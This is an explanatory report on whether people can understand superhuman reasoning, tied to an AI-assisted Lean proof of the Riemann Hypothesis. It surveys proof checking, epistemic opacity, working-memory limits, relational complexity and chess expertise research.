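# Cognitive limits on human understanding of superhuman reasoning

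## Understanding, knowing and checking

In November 2026, software certified a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The mathematician Levent Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, an AI model built by his employer, Anthropic. According to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge wrote in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense".

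Cognitive limits on human understanding are the limits that memory, time, training and the structure of the mind place on what people can follow. Psychologists have measured some of them in the laboratory since the 1950s, and philosophers have argued for much longer about whether some truths are beyond human reach. Until recently, the philosophers' arguments involved only imaginary superior reasoners. There are now real cases of superhuman reasoning in mathematics, in which an AI system reaches correct results that no person has reached, or could reach by the same route. It is not yet known whether any of this reasoning is beyond human understanding in principle, or only beyond what people can manage with their present time, training and tools. The fact that a machine found a proof does not settle this, since people may still be able to understand it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann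 Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) discussed an AI proof of a statement weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, and human experts had already worked through the argument.

### Four states that usually come together

The square root of 2 is not a fraction. A pupil who reads this in a textbook, and has good reason to trust the textbook, knows that it is true.

The usual proof that √2 is irrational is short. Suppose √2 were a fraction p/q in lowest terms. Then p² = 2q², so 2 divides p², and because 2 is prime it must divide p as well. Write p = 2r. Then q² = 2r², so 2 divides q too, which contradicts the assumption that p/q is in lowest terms. A pupil who goes through these lines and finds no gap has checked the result. An engineer who has never seen the proof can still use the result, for instance to conclude that no finite decimal equals √2 exactly.

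The proof that the square root of 2 is irrational must fail if 4 replaces 2, because the square root of 4 is a fraction, 2/1. A pupil who understands the proof can see that it fails at the step justified by "because 2 is prime", since 4 divides 2² without dividing 2. The same pupil can see that the proof needs only some prime that divides the number an odd number of times, so it also works for 3, 6 and 12. A pupil who has only checked the proof line by line may be unable to do any of this.

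Knowing that something is true, checking it, being able to use it, and understanding why it holds are four different states, and a person can be in some of them without the others. Most people who know that a theorem is true have taken somebody's word for it. People can also understand an argument before checking it. Gamburd (2026) recounts in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster explained the main ideas of a proof about fluid equations to Terence Tao in half an hour on the telephone, which is enough time to convey why an argument works but far too little to verify it. Number theorists have proved many results on the condition that a generalised form of the Riemann Hypothesis holds. Where the form that Alpöge proved is strong enough, they can drop the condition without reading his argument.

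They cannot yet use the ideas of the proof, which mattered more. The Oxford number theorist James Maynard put his confidence in the proof at 98 or 99%, but he also said, "We really wanted to know why it was true" (*With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, Hindustan Times).

For most of the history of mathematics, there was little reason to distinguish these states, since the only way to check a proof was to follow it. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proof earned its standing because a reader could go over the argument alone and believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof one does not fully understand. Frank Calegari, a University of Chicago number theorist who blogs as Persiflage, replied in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) that Conrad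 was thinking of a time when a proof could exist only together with its author's understanding, and that "now they are clearly two quite different things". Calegari describes the current situation more accurately, but this doesn't settle whether the change is good, and he tells his own students that understanding is the goal.

### What understanding is

As a working definition, a person understands something if they can say why it holds, what would change if part of it were different, and how to use the idea elsewhere. A different philosopher supports each part, though none of the three would accept the whole definition as it stands. Stephen Grimm takes understanding to be a grasp of how things depend on one another, which lets a person anticipate how a change in one place affects another. Henk de Regt, writing about physics, ties understanding to skill. In his account, a theory is intelligible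 to scientists who can see roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. Catherine Elgin holds that understanding applies to a whole body of ideas and shows in what a person can infer, argue and do with it. She allows that body to include useful falsehoods, such as the frictionless plane. Grimm's account has less room for them because he treats understanding as a kind of knowledge.

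The middle part of the definition, about what would change, applies to mathematics if we vary an argument's assumptions and check which steps still hold, as in going from √2 to √4. The mathematical truths themselves stay fixed, since nothing could have made 2 composite.

Understanding on this definition also comes in degrees, and a person can understand some parts of an argument but not others. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and Claude then supplied key steps. The question of whether he understands the proof has no yes-or-no answer, and the same will be true for most people and most long arguments.

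### What a proof assistant does

A proof assistant is software that checks every logical step of a proof written in a formal language, which has exact rules for what counts as a statement or a step. The proof assistant in the Riemann case is Lean. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes Lean as both a programming language and a proof assistant, and says he uses it mainly for Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics that Lean has already checked.

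A person or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof, using whatever abbreviations are convenient. One large part of Lean expands this text into a minimal language that leaves nothing implicit. A second part, the kernel, is deliberately small and only checks each expanded step against a fixed list of rules. It accepts the proof if every step conforms and rejects it otherwise. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether the accounts balance without knowing the business.

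In the √2 example, the formal proof relies on a library lemma that if a prime divides a square, it also divides the number squared. Using the lemma requires a proof that the divisor is prime, which exists for 2. If the 2 is changed to a 4, the software stops at exactly this line. This is the same place the pupil found, though the software doesn't explain why primes matter. Still, a person could learn something by making such changes and seeing where the proof fails, and to that extent a checker can aid understanding as well as substitute for it.

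Programmers have written the kernel several times in different languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another. The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* offers this as an answer to the concern that using one program to check another's output is circular. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent kernel checked the full proof in under 28 minutes. Two of the other checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

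The kernel establishes that the proof proves the formal statement, but checking that this statement is the theorem people care about is a harder problem. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, warned in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena, that AI-generated code in particular needs further tests before anyone relies on it. The tests check whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. TheHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the network Mastodon, reposted Buzzard's count that of 290 theorems OpenAI had published with Lean code, around 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main theorem.

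Machines can do most of the work on the last three questions, but the first needs a person who understands the definitions. For the Riemann Hypothesis, this took little work because the statement was already in Mathlib and, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it carefully. Certification still required people to understand the short statement and its underlying definitions, but not the 17 million lines of code.

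Henri Poincaré distinguished checking an argument from understanding it long before proof assistants existed. In a passage that Gamburd quotes, he wrote that to understand a theory, it isn't enough to know that "the route one took is not blocked by any obstacles"; one must also know the reasons for taking it. A proof assistant certifies that the steps of a proof are valid, but this doesn't explain why they were chosen.

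### Opaque to whom?

The philosopher Paul Humphreys named this situation in a 2009 article on computer simulation. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that matter for knowing its result. Opacity therefore depends on the person and the date as well as the process. The Riemann proof was partly opaque to Alpöge in November 2026 but may not be in 2028. To a newspaper reader, a different part of it was opaque, and much more thoroughly.

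Humphreys added a stronger notion. A process is *essentially* opaque to someone if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all those elements.

Whether a proof-checking run is opaque depends on which of its elements matter. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counted 1,484,729 declarations that one kernel had to check, and nobody will retrace them by hand. If each one matters, the run is opaque to everyone. But a person who only wants to know whether to believe the verdict might reasonably care about the kernel's rules and the quality of its code, which a logician can study in full. Those rules don't help a person who wants to know why the hypothesis is true, so the same run can be clear enough for someone checking the proof and still be opaque to someone trying to understand it.

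The stronger notion has its own difficulty because it refers to a person's nature, and it is unclear whether that includes having a pencil, a computer, colleagues or forty years to spend.

### Four readings of "in principle"

The same uncertainty affects most claims that something is or is not understandable "in principle". Such a claim can be about an unaided person working in their head; a person with tools and a working lifetime; a community over generations, where no single member has to understand the whole; or an idealised person with unlimited time.

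An unaided person has no chance of reading the 17 million lines in Alpöge's Lean files. An equipped person who read a line a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about 142 years, so she could not finish them either. Thirty colleagues reading at the same rate could divide the lines among themselves and finish in about five years. The length would be no obstacle for a reader with unlimited time.

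On 25 November, five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a rewritten version of the development that proves the same five theorems. Rubinstein gives its length as about 76,000 lines in a compact edition and 300,000 in a readable one. At the same pace, the compact edition would take about eight months and the readable one about two and a half years, both well within a working lifetime. The hypothesis was no easier than before, so the obstacle had been the length of one text of the argument.

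The pace is invented, and compact lines are probably harder to read. Reading the lines is also different from understanding them. Rubinstein wrote his own guide with the help of three AI systems, aiming for an account in the style of classical number theory. It ran to 265 pages by 22 November but rested on thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proved outright. It is also unclear whether a person's equipment should include an AI system that rewrites proofs. If it does, she can follow more as the systems whose output she is trying to understand improve.

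Saying that a community understands a proof can also mislead. Mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem, but a commenter under Persiflage's post says that "nobody understands the full proof". Specialists might dispute that. If the commenter is right, the community understands the proof only in the sense that for each part there is, or was, somebody who could explain it. The idealised reading makes "humans can understand this" easy to defend, but no actual human has the endless time, and presumably the memory, that it assumes.

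Gamburd predicts that AI systems will soon produce proofs that no one has read and that no mind could understand in a single human lifetime. This prediction is about the equipped person, so it could come true even if the community and the idealised reader could still understand such proofs.

### Five kinds of limit

Gamburd expects unreadable proofs because their architecture will be too alien, their individual cases too many and their interconnections too tangled. These obstacles call for different remedies, so it helps to distinguish five kinds of obstacle.

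An argument may require a person to think of **too many things at once**. Working memory, which holds and manipulates what a person is thinking about, is small and fills up quickly. Splitting the argument into pieces helps only if each piece can be understood on its own, and a step in which each of a dozen quantities depends on all the others can't easily be split.

An argument may be **too long**. Here every piece is manageable and there are more pieces than anyone has time for.

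Superhuman reasoning may need **concepts we cannot form**, a limit philosophers call cognitive closure. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from three milder possibilities. An AI system may be more capable than people, have goals unlike theirs, or produce ideas that people were unlikely to think of but can follow once they hear them. The paper proposes that language models may also use internal distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. Researchers might find such a distinction inside a model, measure when it is active, alter it and record the effects without being able to say what it stands for, much as someone can check a proof without understanding it.

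The formal argument in their paper is weaker support than it looks. It shows that an idealised internal state has more possible properties than there are finite descriptions. The same is true of the temperature of a room, if temperature is a continuous quantity, and no one infers from this that thermometers contain alien concepts. Pierucci and colleagues accept that whether trained models use any such properties is an empirical question. Lacking a concept today also doesn't mean that people are unable to form it, since nobody in 1700 had the concept of entropy.

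A truth may have **no short explanation**. Some strings of digits are incompressible, meaning that they have no description appreciably shorter than themselves. A record of a million fair coin tosses is almost certainly like this. A theorem might be similar if it is true only because thousands of unrelated cases each turn out to be true. Some people have seen the four-colour theorem (four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ) this way since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check nearly two thousand configurations. But a long proof doesn't show that no short one exists. The Riemann files, for example, shrank more than two hundredfold in five days, and Alpöge had said that the original code was "full of garbage".

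Last, a process may be **impossible to shortcut**, meaning that nobody can find out how it ends much faster than by running it step by step. This differs from having no short explanation, because the rule that drives the process may fit on one line. A person can understand the rule completely and know from a computer's run what state it leads to after a billion steps, yet be unable to explain why it leads to that state except by pointing to the steps.

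## How many things a person can hold in mind at once

To add 79 and 86 mentally, a person works out that 9 and 6 make 15 (processing), then keeps the 5 in mind while adding the tens (storage). *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) argues that storage and processing are partly distinct. A reader needs both to follow an argument. Psychologists measured storage first, probably because remembered items are easier to count than thoughts.

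### From seven to four

The oldest test of storage is the memory span. An experimenter reads out a string of digits, the participant repeats it, and the strings get longer until the participant fails. Most adults manage about seven digits. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, made this figure famous and explained why the limit is not a fixed amount of information. People can repeat about nine binary digits, which carry one bit each, or about five one-syllable words from a list of a thousand, which carry about ten bits each. The five words therefore carry more than five times as much information as the nine digits. Miller concluded that immediate memory holds a limited number of chunks, and that a chunk can be almost any size.

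Miller also noticed that people can reliably tell apart only about seven levels of a simple quality such as loudness. He suspected that the match with memory span, which is also about seven items, was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence" rather than the result of a shared mechanism.

*The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), a review by the psychologist Nelson Cowan, treats Miller's seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and puts the real limit at three to five chunks. The span test gives a higher number because participants can silently repeat the digits and group them, as most people do with a telephone number. Donald Broadbent had already found in 1975 that people tend to recall items in groups of about three, and suggested that seven might be the combined output of two stores holding three or four items each.

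Cowan's figure fits the results of experiments that remove these aids. Zhijian Chen and Cowan (2009) taught participants pairs of words, then gave them lists to remember while they repeated the word "the", which prevents silent rehearsal. Participants remembered about three units, whether the units were single words or learned pairs, so someone who remembered three pairs remembered six words.

Change detection is a test that leaves little time for rehearsal or grouping. A participant sees N coloured squares for a fraction of a second. After a short blank interval one square reappears, and the participant says whether its colour has changed. Suppose the participant has k of the N squares in memory. The chance that the tested square is one of them is k/N, and in that case the answer is right. Otherwise the participant guesses "changed" with some probability g. The rate of correct "changed"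 answers is then

H = k/N + (1 − k/N)g,

and the rate of false alarms, where the participant says "changed" and nothing has, is

F = (1 − k/N)g.

Subtracting the false alarm rate (F) from the proportion of changes detected (H) corrects for guessing. Multiplying the difference by the number of squares shown (N) gives k = N(H − F), an estimate of how many squares the participant held in mind. A participant who sees eight squares, detects 70% of changes and reports a change on 25% of the trials without one has a k of 8 × (0.70 − 0.25), or 3.6. Adults typically score between three and four.

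The estimate still depends partly on what researchers count. Juan Pascual-Leone's model of working memory has seven units, while Cowan's estimate is four. In *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) ran five experiments to find out why the two numbers differ. They considered two explanations: participants in some tasks have longer to look, and some units of attention go to mental operations rather than items. On the first task, people had the same average capacity after a brief look as after a long one, so viewing time alone does not explain the gap there.

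### Slots or a shared resource

The formula for k assumes that each square is either in memory or not, as if memory had a few slots that each hold one item. In *Changing concepts of working memory* (2014), Wei Ji Ma, Masud Husain and Paul Bays describe the main alternative, in which working memory is a continuous resource that a person spreads over all the items. On this view, there is no fixed limit on the number of items, but as the number grows, each item gets a smaller share and the person remembers it less precisely.

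Experimenters can test this by asking participants to point to the remembered colour on a colour wheel, which measures how far off each answer is. Errors are larger with two squares than with one, which a simple slot model has trouble explaining because two squares would not fill four slots. Its defenders reply that when there is one square to remember, several slots can each hold a copy, and averaging the copies makes the memory more precise. They also point out that with many squares, some answers look like guesses. Resource theorists answer that an item with almost no share of the resource would produce much the same errors.

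The evidence is mixed. Chris Donkin's laboratory at the University of New South Wales modelled response times in change-detection tasks and found signs of all-or-none storage. Many slot-like models still include guessing but no longer require a fixed number of slots. In a 2024 review, Bays, Sebastian Schneegans, Ma and Timothy Brady described models of visual working memory as converging on principles that relate capacity to variability and uncertainty, which is closer to the resource view. The question remains open, but recent work leans towards memories that vary in precision.

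The two views predict different failures when a reader tries to hold too many of an argument's premises in mind. If memory has slots, she loses one premise completely and may notice the gap. If memory is a shared resource, she keeps a rough version of every premise and may go on reasoning with one that is slightly wrong. Under either view, she cannot hold a dozen premises in full detail.

### From items to relations

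A reader has to know how the premises relate to one another as well as what each one says. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, found evidence that the limit affects these connections more than the items themselves. A binding is a temporary link between an item and its place or role. Participants studied word lists of various lengths and were then tested on one randomly chosen word. They made more errors on longer lists, but their wrong answers were mostly other words from the same list and very rarely words from outside it, so they remembered which words they had seen but had lost track of where each belonged. Oberauer analysed the answers with two models, one assuming all-or-none memory and the other continuous strength. In both, longer lists damaged memory for bindings but left memory for items intact, so his conclusion does not depend on which model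 is right.

In 1998, Halford and his co-authors proposed measuring the processing demand of a mental step by its *relational complexity*, the number of variables a person must relate to one another in that step. A task is as complex as its most complex step, assuming the person uses the least demanding strategy available to humans. Counting the peas in a box takes many steps, but each relates only a few variables, so the task has low relational complexity however many peas there are.

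Halford and colleagues illustrate the levels with a choice of restaurant. If the choice depends only on how much money a person has, the relation is binary because it has two variables, money and restaurant. A list of pairs describes it completely.

Suppose the importance of the occasion also matters, and matters more when she has plenty of money. The relation is now ternary, because the effect of an important occasion depends on how much money she has. If hunger also made her extravagant, but only when she was not really poor, the relation would be quaternary, and money, importance, hunger and restaurant would all have to be considered together.

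Proportions are quaternary too. If the 3 in 3/4 = 6/8 becomes a 9, you can restore the equation by changing the 6 to 18, the 4 to 12 or the 8 to 8/3. The right change to any one number depends on the other three. Halford and colleagues suggest that this is why children find proportion so hard.

Each additional variable greatly increases the number of possible combinations. Ten objects form 100 possible ordered pairs, so two binary relations involve at most 200 pairs. A single relation among four things drawn from those ten objects has 10,000 possible combinations. In one of the neural-network models that Halford and colleagues use, the number of units needed to represent a relation among k things grows as n^(k+1), where n is the length of the code for each thing, so one more variable multiplies the number of units by n. A brain that worked like this would perform steadily worse as variables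 were added, with no sharp cut-off, so they propose a "soft" limit of about one quaternary relation. They intend this limit to apply only to deliberate reasoning. Vision handles far more information in parallel, but only the kinds it is specialised for, and people can't change that specialisation by thinking.

### The experiment with bar graphs

In statistics, two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Before 1998, Halford's group asked 30 academics and graduate students for the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten said an interaction between two variables, fourteen said three and six said four. This was weak evidence because people can misjudge their own abilities.

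*How many variables can humans process?* (2005), by Graeme Halford, Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain, directly tested how many variables people can hold in mind at once. Each problem showed bar graphs of made-up results on an everyday topic, such as cakes, next to an incomplete verbal description that participants had to finish so that it matched the graphs. The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience reading this kind of data.

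Suppose people rate fresh chocolate cake 1 point above frozen, and fresh carrot cake 3 points above frozen. The preference for fresh cake is 2 points larger for carrot than for chocolate, which is a two-way interaction. If that gap is 2 points for iced cakes but 5 for plain ones, the difference of 3 is a three-way interaction. If that 3 differs between children and adults, there is a four-way interaction. Each level is a difference between the differences at the level below, so a person has to keep the lower ones in mind to understand the higher one. The statistics tutorial *Interaction (8 of 8)* warns that interactions of four or more variables are usually very difficult to interpret.

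Harder problems would normally have more bars and more words, which could explain worse performance without any limit on relations. Halford and his co-authors therefore compared a three-way problem, which had eight bars, with a pair of two-way problems that also had eight bars in total and about the same amount of text. They compared a four-way problem with a pair of three-way problems in the same way. Every variable had two values, and the graphs accompanied the descriptions, so participants did not have to memorise the data.

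In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and did no better than chance on five-way interactions. Their confidence fell along with their performance. One comment on the four-way problems was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

The result is persuasive because these participants were unusually well prepared and still failed. However, it comes from only 30 people and one kind of task. The experimenters deliberately used made-up data so that participants couldn't build up familiar patterns, since practice would have hidden the limit they wanted to measure. A specialist who has spent ten years on one problem has had time to build up such patterns.

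The limit may also not be exactly four. In 1998 Halford and colleagues counted the outcome as a variable, so a three-way interaction relates four variables. The 2005 experiment counts only four variables in a four-way interaction. The wording of the problems may explain the difference, because it encouraged participants to think of "fresh rated above frozen" as a single preference and so to merge the outcome with the first variable. By the 1998 count, anyone who solved a four-way problem had related five variables. On either count, performance collapsed between three-way and five-way interactions.

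Storage and relational experiments both give a limit of about four. Halford, Cowan and Andrews (2007), in *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge*, proposed that working memory and reasoning have related capacity limits, one on the items a person keeps active and the other on the relations among them. This fits Oberauer's finding about bindings. However, similar numbers don't prove a common cause, as Miller had pointed out about his own limits of about seven.

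### Splitting and packing

People understand many familiar ideas that involve more than four variables. One way around the limit is to split a task into steps and do them one at a time. Glenda Andrews and Halford gave young children rules such as "red above green" and "green above blue" for a tower of coloured blocks. The children found it easier to build the tower than to say in advance whether red or blue would be higher. A child building the tower can use one rule at a time, putting green on blue and then red on green, but to predict the answer she has to combine both rules in her head. When Andrews and Halford made both tasks require the same number of rules per decision, the difference in difficulty disappeared.

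John Sweller used this puzzle: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? Counting back five days from Friday gives Sunday for the day before yesterday, so today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday. Each step is easy, but deciding where to begin is hard because the reader first has to see how all the days relate.

Some relations cannot be split into smaller ones without losing information. Halford and colleagues test for this by checking whether joining the smaller relations gives back exactly the original facts. Suppose John played tennis at the school, John played soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. These facts can be split into two lists, one of who played which game and one of where each game was played. Joining the lists gives back the original three facts and nothing else, so this relation between person, game and place can be split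 without losing information.

If Mark also played soccer at the school, the second list must include soccer at both places. Joining the lists then implies that John played soccer at the school, which nobody reported. A third list of who went where does not rule this out, because John played tennis at the school. Every pair in the false statement is true, so only someone who considers person, game and place together can tell that it is false.

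Anyone with a pencil could work out a five-way interaction in the bar graphs by subtraction, taking differences between pairs of bars, then differences between those differences, and so on. With 32 bars, this takes 31 easy subtractions and gives a correct number, perhaps +2. But the person doing this couldn't work out from that number alone how the children's preference for fresh carrot cake would change if the icing changed. The point of the exercise was to understand how the variables depend on each other, and splitting the problem into subtractions gives the answer without that understanding.

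The other way around the limit is to pack several variables into one. Velocity is distance divided by time, which relates three variables, but a driver reads it from a dial as a single value, such as 60 km/h. Acceleration is then the change in that one value over time, and force is mass times acceleration, with acceleration also treated as one value. Halford and colleagues argue that people can build up to very advanced concepts this way without ever relating more than four variables at once. Packing takes experience, however, as it does for the chess players who remember groups of pieces as units.

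Packing also has a drawback, because a person cannot use the relations inside a packed concept until she unpacks it. This does not matter when a single quantity captures everything about the packed variables that affects the result. To find a car's average acceleration, for example, a person needs its velocity at two moments and the time between them, and it makes no difference whether she worked out a velocity of 60 km/h from 60 km in one hour or from 30 km in half an hour. In symbols, packing w and x together is harmless when a result f(w, x, y, z) can be written as g(h(w, x), y, z), where h(w, x) is that single quantity. In the cake problems, there need not be such a quantity. A participant who learned to treat "fresh carrot cake" as a single item would have fewer variables to relate, but she could no longer see how much of the difference came from freshness and how much from flavour.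 To answer the question, she would have to unpack the item, which would put her over the limit again.

When neither method works, people often simplify by considering the variables two at a time, as a researcher might analyse a three-way experiment with a series of two-way tests. They get most things right but miss the effect that depends on all three variables together. Halford worried about this in jobs such as coordinating firefighters, where a worker under time pressure may leave out a variable and make the wrong decision.

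### The width of a step and the size of an argument

Halford drew a much larger conclusion in the University of Queensland announcement, saying that if the world were five-dimensional, "we would not be able to understand it". But mathematicians regularly work in five dimensions. For example, the distance from the origin to a point in five-dimensional space is the square root of the sum of the squares of its five coordinates. This follows from applying Pythagoras's theorem repeatedly. In two dimensions, d² = x₁² + x₂². The third axis is at right angles to the first two, so d and x₃ are the shorter sides of a new right triangle, and the square of the new distance is d² + x₃². The fourth and fifth coordinates are added in the same way.

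Each application relates three quantities: the old distance, the new coordinate and the new distance. Someone who follows this can explain why the formula holds, extend it to any number of dimensions, and say what would go wrong if one of the axes were tilted. By this report's working definition, she understands the formula even if she cannot picture five directions at right angles to one another. Halford may be right about what people can picture, but the experiment did not test whether they can understand something by taking it in stages.

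He and his co-authors measured how many variables an unaided person can relate in a single mental step when the material is new to her. This limit doesn't restrict the number of steps, so it cannot by itself put a long proof beyond human understanding. For example, the rule of logic that takes a reader from "A" and "if A then B" to "B" relates only three statements, and she can treat each as a single item even if it fills a page. A proof made up entirely of such steps could run to millions of lines without any step exceeding her limit.

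The number of things a person must hold in mind at once matters more when they ask why a proof works than when they check each line. The proof may work because a dozen quantities balance one another in a way that can't be seen by looking at two or three of them at a time. Unless someone finds a concept that combines these quantities, a mathematician could accept every line and still be unable to see the balance.

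## Chunking and expertise

A concept that combines a dozen quantities works as a chunk, a group of elements that a person can treat as one item because it is stored in long-term memory. A beginner in algebra has to keep track of three terms in x² + 6x + 9, while someone with practice sees the square of x + 3 and has working memory left for the rest of the argument. How much a person can understand therefore depends partly on how many chunks she can learn and on whether the material contains patterns worth learning.

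### How a chunk forms

The psychologist and economist Herbert Simon and his colleagues built computer models of how people learn chunks. One model, CHREST, simulates the memory of chess players. In *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, Gobet and Simon describe its long-term memory as having a branching index. Each branch tests one feature of a new pattern, and the results lead to the stored pattern that fits best. If the stored pattern is correct but incomplete, the model adds the missing detail, which takes about 2 seconds of simulated time. If it conflicts with the new pattern, the model adds a branch ending in a new chunk, which takes about 8 seconds. The 8-second figure comes from experiments on how fast people learn verbal material.

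Suppose a student has stored x² + 6x + 9 as a chunk and now sees x² + 6x + 8. The first two terms lead her to the pattern she knows, but the last one doesn't match, so she needs a new chunk, (x + 2)(x + 4). The next time she sees x² + 6x + 8, she recognises it in a fraction of a second.

Only a label for the chunk then has to enter working memory, while the contents stay in long-term memory. If the student needs to know where the 6x came from, she uses the label to retrieve 2x and 4x.

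Chunking lets a few slots in working memory give access to many elements. Four labels that each point to a chunk of five elements give access to 20 elements. Chunks can also contain other chunks. If the four labels point to large chunks, each containing four smaller chunks of four elements, they give access to 64 elements. Working memory capacity stays the same, but the person must already have learned 20 chunks (4 large and 16 small).

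### What chess masters remember

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how strong and weak chess players think, and found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, or even fewer, but remember positions much better. After seeing a position from an unfamiliar game for five seconds, masters and grandmasters could put 23 or 24 of its 25 pieces back in the right places.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the experiment with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. In positions from the middle of real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. The master did worse than de Groot's, probably because some positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces, and he complained that he could not get the "sense" of those. On quieter positions he placed 81% of the pieces correctly. When Chase and Simon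 scattered the pieces at random, all three players did worse than the beginner did on real positions. The master placed about two pieces correctly and the beginner about three.

To find the chunks, Chase and Simon also asked the players to copy a position that stayed in view, and assumed that a player takes in one chunk at each glance. Players usually placed pieces from the same glance less than 2 seconds apart, and these pieces tended to defend each other, stand next to each other or share a colour. Pieces from different glances were related in these ways little more often than chance would predict. Pauses in the memory task divided the pieces in much the same way. More than three-quarters of the master's chunks were of a few very familiar types, such as chains of pawns and the pieces around a castled king.

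The master averaged 7.7 chunks on middle-game positions and the beginner 5.3. This was unexpected because, if everyone has the same number of slots, a master should remember larger chunks than a beginner but no more of them. Gobet and Simon later traced much of the difference to the physical chess set. A person can hold only about six pieces in one hand, so a master with a large chunk in mind had to stop and pick up more, and the experimenters counted the pause as the start of another chunk. When players used a computer instead, they usually placed three or four chunks, close to Cowan's estimate of the capacity of working memory. Masters' largest chunks averaged more than 14 pieces.

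Stronger players recall random boards slightly better than weaker players do, although textbooks came to say that experts lose their whole advantage when the material has no structure. Chase and Simon's experiment had only three players, too few to reveal a small difference. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest players beat the weakest in all of them except Chase and Simon's. The advantage was only about one piece for every 400 points on the Elo scale, which chess organisations use to rate players, compared with about five pieces on real positions. A random board contains a few familiar pairs and trios of pieces by accident, and someone who knows more patterns recognises more of them. The small advantage therefore supports the chunking theory. It is harder to explain if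 masters rely mainly on a general description of the position, because a random position has no plan or opening to describe.

Chess chunks evidently also include where a pattern stands on the board, as well as how its pieces relate. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, showed players mirror images of real positions. Reflecting a board from left to right preserves every attack and defence, yet players remembered the reflected positions less well. In a simulation, recall fell from about 65% of the pieces to 53%. Mathematicians may have a similar difficulty with a proof that puts familiar ideas in an unfamiliar presentation, which would make a machine-written proof look more alien than it is.

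### Templates

Simple chunking could not explain the best performances. Seven labels in working memory, each pointing to five pieces, would let a player recall 35 pieces. But *Templates in chess memory* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) reports that one chess master practised until he could recall nine boards in a row, placing as many as 160 pieces correctly. Masters also remember a position well after doing an unrelated task, even though that task should push the labels out of working memory.

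Template theory, which Gobet and Simon proposed to explain these results, adds a special kind of chunk called a template. It has a fixed core and some open slots for details that vary, and a slot may already contain its usual value. One template that CHREST learned has a core of 13 pieces, typical of a particular opening. In Gobet and Simon's example position, the slots supply five more pieces, including a king and a rook, so a single label gives access to 18 pieces. Filling a slot takes about a quarter of a second, so filling five takes little more than a second, whereas learning five new chunks would take 40 seconds.

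With template slots turned on, the largest version of CHREST recalled 84% of a real chess position after ten seconds, and about 64% with them off. Human masters averaged 92%.

Familiar methods of proof may work similarly. A pupil who has learned the proof that √2 is irrational as a template, with a slot for the 2, can put 3 in the slot to prove that √3 is irrational, without learning a new proof.

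### One student's 79 digits

Memory training offers a more direct test of whether practice enlarges working memory or only helps people work around its limits. In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980), one student practiced repeating strings of random digits for more than 230 hours, and his span rose from 7 digits to 79. Ericsson's *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, in Nautilus, describes the student, co-author Steve Faloon, as a typical undergraduate.

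Faloon, a keen runner, heard 3, 4, 9, 2 and thought of 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a time close to the world record for the mile. He turned groups that made no sense as running times into ages or dates. He then arranged the groups into larger groups, in a practised order, so that he could recall them one at a time when repeating the digits. This arrangement is a *retrieval structure*, a set of prepared places in long-term memory to which a person can quickly attach new information.

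When the experimenters switched from digits to consonants, his span fell to about six. After hundreds of hours of practice with digits, his memory for letters was still ordinary because he couldn't encode them as running times.

Staszewski, in *A Theory of Skilled Memory*, studied another normal adult, known as DD, who reached 104 digits. Ericsson and his co-authors concluded that with the right system there is "seemingly no limit to memory performance with practice". This may be true of repeating digits, but Faloon did not have to relate the digits to one another, whereas someone following an argument has to relate its premises.

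### Long-term working memory

People with other skills can also keep more in mind than four chunks would suggest. Besides the digit experts, Chase and Ericsson studied an expert in mental calculation and a waiter who memorised orders. They proposed that such people store new information in long-term memory as they work, and label it so they can retrieve it almost at once. They also cite an older example, the expert telegrapher, who could write down a Morse message while staying 15 to 20 words behind it.

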